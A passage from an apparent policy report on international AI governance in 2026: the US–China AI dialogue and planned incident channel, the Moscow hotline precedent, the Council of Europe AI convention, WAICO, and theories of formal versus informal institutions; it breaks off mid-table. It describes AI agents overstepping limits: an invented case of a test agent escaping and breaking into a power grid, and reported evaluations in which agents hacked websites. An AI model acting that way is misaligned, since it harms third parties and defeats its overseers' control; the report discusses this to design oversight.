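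Economic officials replaced diplomats and security officials on both sides. Bessent is responsible for the AI dialogue because it grew out of the trade negotiations that Trump had assigned to him, according to the Asia Society. He Lifeng handles finance and trade with the United States. Both men are close enough to their presidents to get a decision, unlike the Geneva delegations. But the US Treasury has rarely dealt with AI, and Bessent's staff is small.

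The people who understand the models work elsewhere. The largest group of civilian evaluators in the United States is at CAISI, the government testing centre, which has no power over the release of a model and is in a weak position. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for a time. Some of the work is secret, such as the Energy Department's tests of whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

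China has no single counterpart to CAISI. Its internet regulator approves generative AI services, other ministries control industrial policy and policing, and the foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct any of them. The China AI Safety and Development Association doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do. If Bessent wanted to send a testing expert to compare methods, that expert would have no obvious person to meet.

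### One agreement with two names

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments then published separate accounts, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items in the Chinese account.

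| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | In November 2026 | By November |
| Warning system | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents |
| Terminology | Uses "AI" throughout | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" |

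The American wording comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

The two accounts agree closely except on the name. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. He wrote that Xi seemed to like it, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. China has not adopted the term. The difference could matter if officials ever write down what the channel covers. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. No incident so far has involved such a system, so a channel for "SI incidents", read literally, would not cover any of them.

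The two sides also described the purpose differently. Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

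### What happened in Shenzhen

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China published an account of the meeting. The United States had not done so when Bloomberg's report, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, appeared in The Straits Times, and no White House account seems to have followed by early December. There is therefore no published text from the meeting that both governments endorse.

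| Claim about Shenzhen | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The two sides should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account |
| Both sides promised more cooperation on AI | The Chinese account |
| The two leaders will set up "joint guardrails" | Trump, speaking to reporters on 20 November |
| Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on the television channel CNBC on 20 November |

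Global Times (2026) reports Xi's remarks. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). As president, he can speak for his government, but without details China has little to hold him to.

Bessent's claim would be the most important result of the talks if China confirmed it. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, whereas the commitment Bessent described would cover every kind of force. But his wording varied within one interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would forbid a ship's defences from shooting down a missile without a human decision, and the second probably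 would not. Xi's published remark about human control doesn't mention the armed forces.

It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No public report describes a separate meeting of officials that month or any exchange of test methods. The governments may count the summit itself as the exchange, but the two presidents had a full agenda and are unlikely to have compared testing procedures.

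Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting this year. As of early December, neither side had published an AI agenda for it.

### What an incident channel needs

The channel is meant to help a government that finds AI agents inside its power grid learn quickly whether another country has attacked it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline a step in the right direction because neither government currently has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not deliberate.

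To be usable, the channel needs at least five things:

- a definition of an incident, so that both sides know what the channel is for
- a threshold, so that they know how serious an incident must be before they have to report it
- staff at each end, at all hours, who can reach the people in charge
- a way to authenticate messages, so that nobody can impersonate a government
- rules for what each side does after an alert

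An invented case shows how these work together. An American company is testing an AI agent by having it look for flaws in a copy of the software that power companies use. The agent reaches the open internet through a badly configured connection, finds a Chinese grid operator that runs the same software, and breaks in. It copies some files and changes an administrator's password. The operator's engineers notice an intruder working from rented servers in Virginia.

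The Chinese officials first have to decide whether this is an AI incident. Their logs show a skilled intruder, which could be a person or a program. They cannot use the channel yet if the definition covers only events that certainly involve AI, but a definition that includes anything that might involve AI would cover most serious hacking. A workable definition might let either side ask whether an intruder is the other's before knowing whether AI is involved.

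Suppose the two governments set the threshold for reporting at any agent that enters a system on which public safety depends, even if it does no damage. The break-in clearly qualifies, but the American government can report it only if the company has noticed it and told officials. The agreement therefore depends on a domestic rule requiring developers to report an escaped agent within hours, because a company that fears a fine or a fall in its share price may prefer to investigate for a week first.

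The message then has to reach someone who can act on it. A duty officer at the US Treasury could take the call but probably couldn't identify the company, let alone stop the agent. That officer would need a list of contacts at every major developer, and the Chinese officer would need a similar list for power companies, ports and banks.

Suppose the Americans find the agent and reply that a company lost control of it and is shutting it down. Codes agreed in advance can prove that the reply comes from the US government, but not that it is true, since a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The Americans could make their account more credible by giving the addresses of the servers and the minute at which the agent will stop. If the intrusion ends at that minute, the Chinese know that the sender controls the agent, but not that the break-in was an accident.

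The rules for what happens after an alert therefore matter most. The two sides might agree that the receiving government will acknowledge an alert within an hour and will not retaliate while it checks the explanation. The sending government would preserve the agent's logs and list every file the agent had touched. Both would find this uncomfortable, because the logs could reveal how the company's model works and the Chinese questions could reveal which parts of the grid are weakest. But without some such exchange, nobody could check an apology sent through the channel.

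Very little of this is publicly settled.

| Element | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existence of a channel | Both governments agreed to establish one; neither has announced that it is working |
| Definition of an incident | None published |
| Threshold | None published; Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents |
| Staff | Neither government has named an office |
| Authentication | Nothing published |
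| Rules after an alert | Nothing published |

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) identified the same gaps. Officials may have settled some of these points in private. They would have good reason to keep authentication codes secret, but less reason to hide the definition, because AI companies would need it to report anything.

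### The record of the Moscow hotline

Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. They chose text to give translators time and reduce the risk of mishearing. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators sent test messages around the clock.

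The hotline's best-known use came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship in the eastern Mediterranean. Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why, because Soviet forces nearby might otherwise have mistaken the flight for an American entry into the war.

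That message explained an alarming event before the other side misread it, as an AI channel would have to do. The hotline had staff, secure equipment and a duty to deliver messages, but no definition of a crisis and no threshold for use. It worked without them because the leaders decided for themselves when to write, and crises on that scale were rare. Johnson also knew where his aircraft were going. AI incidents may be much more frequent, and they begin inside companies, so a president may have no explanation to give until a developer works out what happened.

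The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. Their defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a telephone link. In August 2022, China suspended several military contacts in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused the call and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

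On these occasions China withheld contact during a dispute, which is when an incident channel would matter most. A duty to acknowledge alerts would therefore be more useful than better equipment. The two militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This suggests that neither side is satisfied with the present arrangements, but it doesn't reveal much about what the memorandum would contain.

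### Whether two governments are enough

The main argument for talks between only the United States and China is their AI capability. According to the UN panel, the two countries together have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. They can also discuss military AI, which the UN's Dialogue is not allowed to do, and China is not a member of the network where American allies share testing methods. Professors and retired officials from both countries already meet unofficially, but they cannot order a company to stop an AI agent or promise that an army will hold its fire.

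Specialists disagree about how much to attempt:

- Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.
- Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biosecurity.
- MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to share methods of finding and reducing risks, with no bargaining and no commitments.

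The last proposal, an exchange of methods, has the best chance of surviving a downturn in relations because neither side has to trust the other to keep a promise. But it still raises the question of access to models. Some Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without using it, and in Washington that sounds like a request for American technology. Anthropic has already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, as the Asia Society suggests, since neither government wants terrorists to get help with biological or nuclear weapons. Hacking is a harder subject for talks because each government suspects the other of doing it.

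The modest version also needs a way to handle emergencies. Experts who meet twice a year can compare tests, but they can't respond to the hypothetical break-in at three in the morning. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow emergency contact outside the schedule, which would need most of the rules listed above.

The talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reported. Trump has two years left in office. He also went from reluctance about guardrails in September to announcing joint ones in November, and he could reverse himself as quickly. A change of president has already ended the Geneva channel. A named office with a budget and a published duty to answer would be harder to abandon, though a determined president could still ignore it.

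Chip exports are a more immediate threat to the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep them out of the AI talks, and McGuire agrees, although he favours much tighter controls. In practice, the same people handle both. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, helped draft the restrictions that the US Commerce Department imposed on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures but went ahead with the summit and kept AI on the agenda, so the dispute has not stopped the talks so far. The talks may face a harder test after 10 January 2027, when the trade truce between the two countries is due to expire.

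Other countries have no part in the channel, even though an agent may harm them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, and one of the targets was an Australian government data portal. Australia is an American ally and could presumably contact Washington, but a country with weaker ties to both governments would have to rely on someone passing the warning on. MacCarthy and Schonander think the bilateral talks could eventually grow into a wider network of specialised regulators. An earlier and easier step would be for both governments to promise to alert any third country whose systems an escaped agent has entered, as well as each other.

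## Two treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The US–China talks rest on announcements that either president could reverse without breaking a legal duty. Governments have also tried to put AI cooperation into treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

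Parties to the convention accept duties about how AI may affect people's rights. WAICO's founders mainly agree to set up an organisation for sharing skills and technology and aligning technical standards.

### Who negotiated the convention

The Council of Europe's members negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Companies, academics and civil society groups took part as observers. China and India did not take part, and Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

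Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. Countries that helped to negotiate it may sign at any time. Any other state can join only after the convention is in force, and only if every existing party supports inviting it, so a single party could keep a newcomer out.

### What a government must do

The full text is in the Council of the EU's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It applies to AI that public authorities use, and to AI that private firms use on their behalf. Each party must:

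- identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- document systems that could significantly affect human rights
- give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain
- set up or name an independent body to oversee compliance
- assess whether some uses of AI need a ban or moratorium

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to detect fraud and stops a family's payments because of the model's output. Under the convention, the office should have records of how it uses the system, and the family should learn enough to challenge the decision. But the government decides how much explanation is enough and whether the complaint goes to a tribunal, an ombudsman or a data protection agency.

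Most of the duties leave governments similar discretion. Governments must require testing before first use only "where appropriate". They must "seek to ensure", as the context requires, that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Once in force, the convention would be binding but imprecise, and would delegate little authority.

### Companies, security and research

The convention gives governments more choice in how they handle private companies than public authorities. A government must address the risks from companies' use of AI, but it can either apply the convention's main duties to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025, according to Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website. The EU also filed a declaration about private actors when it ratified, and it already regulates companies through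 its AI Act.

If a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, the customer's rights under the convention therefore depend on the government's choice. One country could require the bank to give the customer the same information a benefits office would, while another could rely on its existing consumer law.

Three further limits apply:

- National security: a party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international human rights law.
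- Defence: the convention does not cover it at all.
- Research and development: the convention does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption matters most for advanced AI, because some of its dangers appear before release. A developer that tests an unreleased model on its own isolated servers would normally fall outside the convention. The exemption is harder to apply to the OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, during which agents broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the testing threatened the privacy of Hugging Face's users, which would bring it within the convention's scope. A government could plausibly read the exemption either way.

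### One ratification out of five

The Council of Europe convention had ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway and the EU, Irish Tech News reported. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

A state that signs the convention becomes a party only when it ratifies, which means formally accepting the treaty after any domestic approval it needs. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*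 (2026) reported that the EU was still the only signatory to have ratified in September.

The convention was therefore not in force in early December 2026. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the next month. Even if four governments had ratified in September, it could not have taken effect before 1 January 2027.

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from member states. Because the EU joined as a bloc, those three will most likely come from members outside it. At least twelve of these have signed, including Britain, Norway, Iceland and Ukraine, according to the signature dates in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and the list of first-day signatories. None of them had ratified the convention two years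 after it opened for signature.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", Portfolio reported. It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs gains a reputation for supporting human rights in AI without having to change its laws straight away. Signing still has some legal effect, because international law requires signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before they ratify it.

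A less cynical explanation for the delay is that ratification can require a parliamentary vote, agreement between ministries and a review of existing law. Portfolio also suggests that governments may be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would begin meeting once the convention is in force. It could recommend how to interpret the text, consider amendments, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. It is not a court and cannot impose penalties, but over time its recommendations could create expectations that governments would find awkward to ignore.

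### From a proposal to 38 founders

China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation on 26 July 2025, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai. President Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea that November, and in June 2026 officials said they were speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

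UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight more countries signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
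|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

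The first column of names comes from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. Supercar Blondie is an entertainment site, but its totals for Africa and Asia match Reuters' totals. It does not specify which of the two Congos signed. The table has 37 countries, and by 12 August Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi was referring to 38 founders.

China is the only founder with companies at the frontier of AI development. No G7 or EU country has signed, and South Korea and Israel are not in the table. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined, although they belong to the BRICS group of large emerging economies, as do seven of the founders. Anna Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, writes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority") that Singapore was still considering its invitation and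 Bangladesh preferred to be an observer.

A few countries have joined groups on both sides. Georgia has signed both the Council of Europe convention and the WAICO agreement. Kenya and the United States both belong to the network of government testing institutes.

### How the organisation would work

Russia's foreign ministry has published the text of the agreement, and Sytnik describes its main provisions. Any state may join WAICO, which has two permanent organs, a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. Like the UN's Dialogue, WAICO may deal only with civilian uses of AI.

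The money comes from members' annual contributions, joint projects and, if the council agrees, voluntary gifts from states, companies or individuals. The agreement does not limit how much one donor may give or require a public register of donations, whereas gifts to the UN's new bodies must be public.

WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states. The agreement does not provide for a permanent, independent body of scientific or technical experts, which is surprising for an organisation that plans to work on standards. For expertise, the council would have to rely on the secretariat, or on whichever governments can send specialists.

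On paper, WAICO has all five institutional features that Guey and colleagues count when they score a body's formality, but it is still being set up. China ratified the agreement in early November 2026, the first of the 38 founders to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian government accepted it later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of ratifications, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

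Published accounts of the agreement do not give the number of ratifications it needs to take effect. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) states that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted it. The date most likely belongs to the decree, so it is not good evidence that WAICO is legally in force.

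### Who could establish a breach

The convention's most precise duty is reporting. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private actors. If the convention took effect for Norway on 1 January 2027, Norway's first report would be due by the start of 2029. The Council of Europe's staff, who will serve the conference, could easily tell if Norway missed the deadline. The conference could then ask for the report, but it could not fine Norway.

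A breach of the duties that matter more to the public would be much harder to establish. If the family in the benefits case received a two-line explanation, Norway could argue that this was enough for them to contest the decision. A Norwegian court or oversight body might disagree. Another party could raise the matter at the conference, although governments rarely use diplomacy to pursue a benefits claim by someone they have no connection to. The convention gives the family no right to take the case to an international body.

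According to Sytnik, the clearest duty in the WAICO agreement is to pay the annual contribution. The secretariat could see from its own payment records which members had not paid. A dispute about something harder to measure, such as whether a member had helped to harmonise standards, would go to consultations because the agreement has no compulsory arbitration. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that members must regulate their AI companies or protect anyone from a dangerous system.

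Xi's speech contained more measurable promises than the treaty appears to. He pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and cooperation centres with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. He also promised an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Observers could check in 2031 whether China had kept these promises, but they appear to be China's own pledges, so China would not break the treaty if it fell short.

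### Are the convention's exemptions too wide?

Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, called the convention a "strong and balanced text" with a potentially global reach. The best argument for it is that a treaty stays in force until a party formally withdraws, while a summit declaration can disappear from the next host's agenda, as the Bletchley warnings did in New Delhi. But a party can leave the convention with only a few months' notice, so the treaty alone is a modest barrier to withdrawal. The laws and oversight bodies a government creates to comply would probably last longer, because a parliament would have to repeal them.

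The exemptions are easy to criticize because they leave the convention weakest on companies, which build nearly all advanced AI, and on security agencies, which use it in some of the most intrusive ways. A state could ratify the convention, choose "other appropriate measures" for companies, classify its surveillance as national security and change very little.

Defenders can reply that other human rights law still applies in the gaps. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester, without any treaty on AI. The Council of Europe's members remain subject to that court, but people in the United States, Canada and Japan have no access to it. In Europe, where people can already turn to the court, the convention's most plausible benefit is prevention. A court usually rules years after the harm, while the convention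 requires governments to look for risks beforehand and keep the records a victim would need.

The flexible wording was also meant to attract countries outside Europe, fewer of which might have signed a stricter text. That compromise has produced little so far. The United States signed under President Biden, but the present administration objects to heavy regulation of AI and seems unlikely to ratify. If the United States stays out, the parties will have accepted weaker rules on companies without gaining the country where most of the leading ones are based.

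### Would China control WAICO?

Supporters see WAICO as a place for countries that other AI bodies leave out. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and Guterres argues that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Most of the founding countries do not belong to the G7, the OECD or the network of testing institutes. They can vote at the UN, but Sytnik points out that the UN only gives states a forum to agree on principles and does not distribute chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. WAICO is meant to match countries that need these with countries that can supply them.

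The main worry is that China, as host, will dominate WAICO. The headquarters is in Shanghai, China keeps the treaty records, and the Chinese government is handling the launch. The agreement requires members to consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and the secretariat's staff, but it does not make the chair rotate between regions. China has long promoted its technical standards abroad, for instance by writing them into contracts and aid programmes. If WAICO's members adopted a standard that Chinese systems already met, Chinese suppliers would have an advantage in 38 countries.

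The voting rule offers some protection. If all 38 founders joined and the two-thirds majority covered all of them, a proposal would need 26 votes. The 13 African founders could block it on their own, and China could be outvoted. However, states may hesitate to vote against a supplier they depend on, and a government with two AI specialists will struggle to challenge a draft that a well-staffed secretariat has spent months preparing. Sytnik similarly argues that equal votes do not mean an equal part in preparing decisions. Sytnik is a Russian expert and Russia is a founder, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as Western hostility.

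A rotating chair, a cap on donations from any one source and a public list of donors would address much of this. The council could perhaps adopt some of these as internal rules without reopening the treaty.

It is also unclear what WAICO can deliver. It has no published budget. If the 37 other founders split all of China's training places equally, each would get about 27 a year. China has few advanced chips to spare because American export controls limit its own supply, but it can more easily share open models. Any country may already download these, though many would need help to adapt and run them. Such help could be valuable to a small government, and it would be easier to provide than access to computing power.

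Joining WAICO may also put a country's place in the American-led alliance Pax Silica at risk. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement a month later. The WAICO agreement allows this, but Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states in both groups could be expelled from Pax Silica. If Washington carried out the threat, joining WAICO would reduce the choice of partners for countries that had hoped to widen it.

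India will be an important test of whether WAICO can speak for developing countries beyond China's partners. India wants to speak for them itself and used the New Delhi summit to claim that role. The BRICS leaders' declaration of September 2026, issued under India's chairmanship, welcomed China's AI conference but did not mention WAICO. China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027 and could raise Indian membership of WAICO then. Sytnik expects India to join only if WAICO gives its members real influence over decisions.

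## What makes a dialogue formal or informal

China signed the WAICO treaty in July 2026, and two months later it agreed with the United States on an informal channel for AI incidents. Long before governments held talks on AI, political scientists were trying to explain why a government chooses a formal agreement in one case and an informal one in another.

Informal organisations used to be rare. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, counted 14 of them in 1960, 31 in 1975 and 179 in 2005, when they made up about a third of all intergovernmental organisations. The G20 group of large economies is a prominent example. Informal organisations can look official. For example, the terms of reference of a regional group on money laundering describe it as a multilateral organisation, but add that its authority "does not derive from an international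 treaty".

Roger counts an organisation as informal only if no treaty created it and it has little permanent administrative structure. Some organisations meet only one of these conditions.

Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in a working paper that became a 2013 article, also require an informal organisation to have members who expect to keep meeting, which excludes a series of conferences for invited guests. By that test, the AI summits are not even an informal organisation, because each host draws up its own guest list.

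### Five explanations

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argued that states choose informal agreements over treaties when they want to act quickly and quietly, avoid a fight over ratification, make their promises less visible, or stay free to change or abandon them. Treaties are more credible because states stake their reputations on them, but informal agreements can still deal with grave matters, as the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis did.

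Informal commitments can leave a state's obligations unclear, as Lipson's notes on SALT II show. The United States signed this nuclear arms treaty but never ratified it. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviet Union did the same. International lawyers considered this a clear commitment, but the Reagan administration kept arguing about it for another year, and even then the president left it uncertain which parts he would observe.

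The second explanation is uncertainty, which Lipson developed with two colleagues a decade later. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) assume that states design institutions deliberately to solve particular problems. They offer sixteen "conjectures" about how the problem affects membership, the range of issues, central machinery, voting and flexibility. They also separate three kinds of uncertainty, each of which calls for a different design. The AI examples in this table are illustrations.

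| What states are unsure about | Example from AI | Expected design |
|---|---|---|
| How the world works | Whether training methods will produce agents that hide their aims | Flexible rules, pooled research and a veto or similar protection for each state |
| What others are doing | Whether a rival is secretly training a forbidden model | A central body that collects and interprets information |
| What others want | Whether a rival wants safety or only a lead | Demanding entry rules that only committed states will accept |

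Scientific uncertainty therefore favours flexible arrangements, which need not be informal. Koremenos and colleagues count non-binding "soft law" as one kind of flexibility, but their other example is the Antarctic Treaty. Its parties could change it only by unanimous consent for the first thirty years, while they learned how it worked. Since then, any party has been able to press for renegotiation under majority rule.

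Vabulas and Snidal put more weight on confidentiality and control. Rivals may not want a permanent secretariat that holds their files and develops its own views. If the host rotates instead, governments give up less sovereignty, but they lose an independent organiser, and each host tends to demand more say over the agenda. The AI summits show both effects.

Roger summarises the conditions under which these and similar writers expect an informal body. Two AI cases can be set against his list.

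| Condition | An informal body is likelier when it is | US–China talks point to | WAICO points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the future | High | Informal | Informal |
| Urgency | High | Informal | Formal |
| Sensitivity of the subject | High | Informal | Formal |
| Incentive to cheat and conflict of interests | Low | Formal | Unclear |
| Number of members and issues | Small | Informal | Formal |

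Counting the conditions gives the right answer in both cases. However, the list does not weight the conditions, and two of them will often conflict for rivals. The United States and China have secrets to protect, which favours informality, but each also has reason to cheat, which favours an independent body that could check compliance.

Roger himself thinks this approach leaves out domestic politics and power. Officials may prefer an informal body because it leaves them freer to act abroad, and politicians may use one to get around opponents at home. If states disagree about the form, the more powerful ones are likely to get their way. He points out, as evidence against the other accounts, that regional bodies that deal with money laundering, banking and measurement differ in formality although they face similar problems.

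He also tested the accounts statistically on organisations founded between 1950 and 2005. The type of problem had some effect, but so did domestic constraints and the independence of officials in powerful states. He concludes that many informal bodies may be poorly matched to the problems they are meant to solve. His data end long before the first AI summit, so they can show how governments have generally behaved but can't explain why they chose any particular AI forum.

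The last explanation is rivalry between institutions. In 2014 the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new body to contest the rules of an existing one. They may have little choice, because institutions adapt slowly. Koremenos and colleagues cite Japan and Germany, which have been unable to reverse the decision of 1944–45 that left them out of the UN Security Council. A dissatisfied group can also move an issue to another existing forum. The countries that generate most patents took intellectual property to the World Trade Organization because it had better enforcement than the UN's specialised agency.

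This account is better at predicting who will found a body than what form it will take. In *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (2020), Vabulas and Snidal argue that established powers use informal organisations to preserve their privileges, and that rising powers use them too. A dissatisfied China could therefore have founded either a formal or an informal body.

### Agreeing on a test and agreeing to hold back

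The type of problem should also affect how much machinery an agreement needs. Two small games show why.

In the first game, two government institutes each have their own method for testing AI agents. Comparable results add 4 to each institute's payoff, and switching to the other's method subtracts 1 from the payoff of the institute that switches. The first number in each cell is the first institute's payoff.

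| | Second institute uses method A | Second institute uses method B |
|---|---|---|
| First institute uses method A (its own) | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First institute uses method B | −1, −1 | 3, 4 (B is the second institute's own) |

The institutes disagree only about whose method to use, a difference of one point. Suppose they settle on method A. The second institute would have preferred B, but if it goes back to B alone, its payoff falls from 3 to 0. The first institute has even less reason to switch. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing, and the institutes need a meeting and a written procedure but no inspectors or penalties.

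Koremenos and colleagues likewise treat technical standards as a case where nobody has an incentive to cheat. The network of government testing institutes mostly fits this description, since its members aligned their methods with very little formal structure. But the same theory predicts open membership, because everyone gains when more countries use a standard. The network has stayed at ten members and does not include China, so something other than the testing problem must explain its entry rule. The lack of an incentive to cheat also applies only to the choice of method. An institute could use the agreed test and still not disclose a bad result for a company in its own country.

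The second game is a race. Two states promise not to build a certain kind of model. If both keep the promise, each gets 3. A state that cheats while its partner holds back gets 5. The partner detects the cheating with probability *p*, and the cheat then pays a penalty *F*. On average, cheating is therefore worth

> 5 − *p* × *F*

Restraint holds only if this is no more than 3, so *p* × *F* must be at least 2. The penalty must be at least 4 if the chance of detection is 0.5, and at least 20 if the chance is 0.1.

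Even a penalty of 4 is larger than the entire benefit of mutual restraint, and a penalty of 20 is almost seven times as large. It is hard to see how one great power could impose such a penalty on another except by ending the cooperation. Suppose that a year in which both states race is worth 1 to each, so that each loses 2 for every year without restraint. A penalty of 4 then means two years without cooperation, and a penalty of 20 means ten. A threat to race for ten years is not very believable, because ten years is longer than two American presidential terms and the state that carries out the threat also loses 2 a year.

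False alarms make the problem worse. If monitors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability 0.05, that state expects to lose 0.05 × *F*, and restraint holds only if (*p* − 0.05) × *F* is at least 2.

| Chance of detecting a cheat | Penalty needed | Years of lost cooperation | Penalty needed with 5 per cent false alarms |
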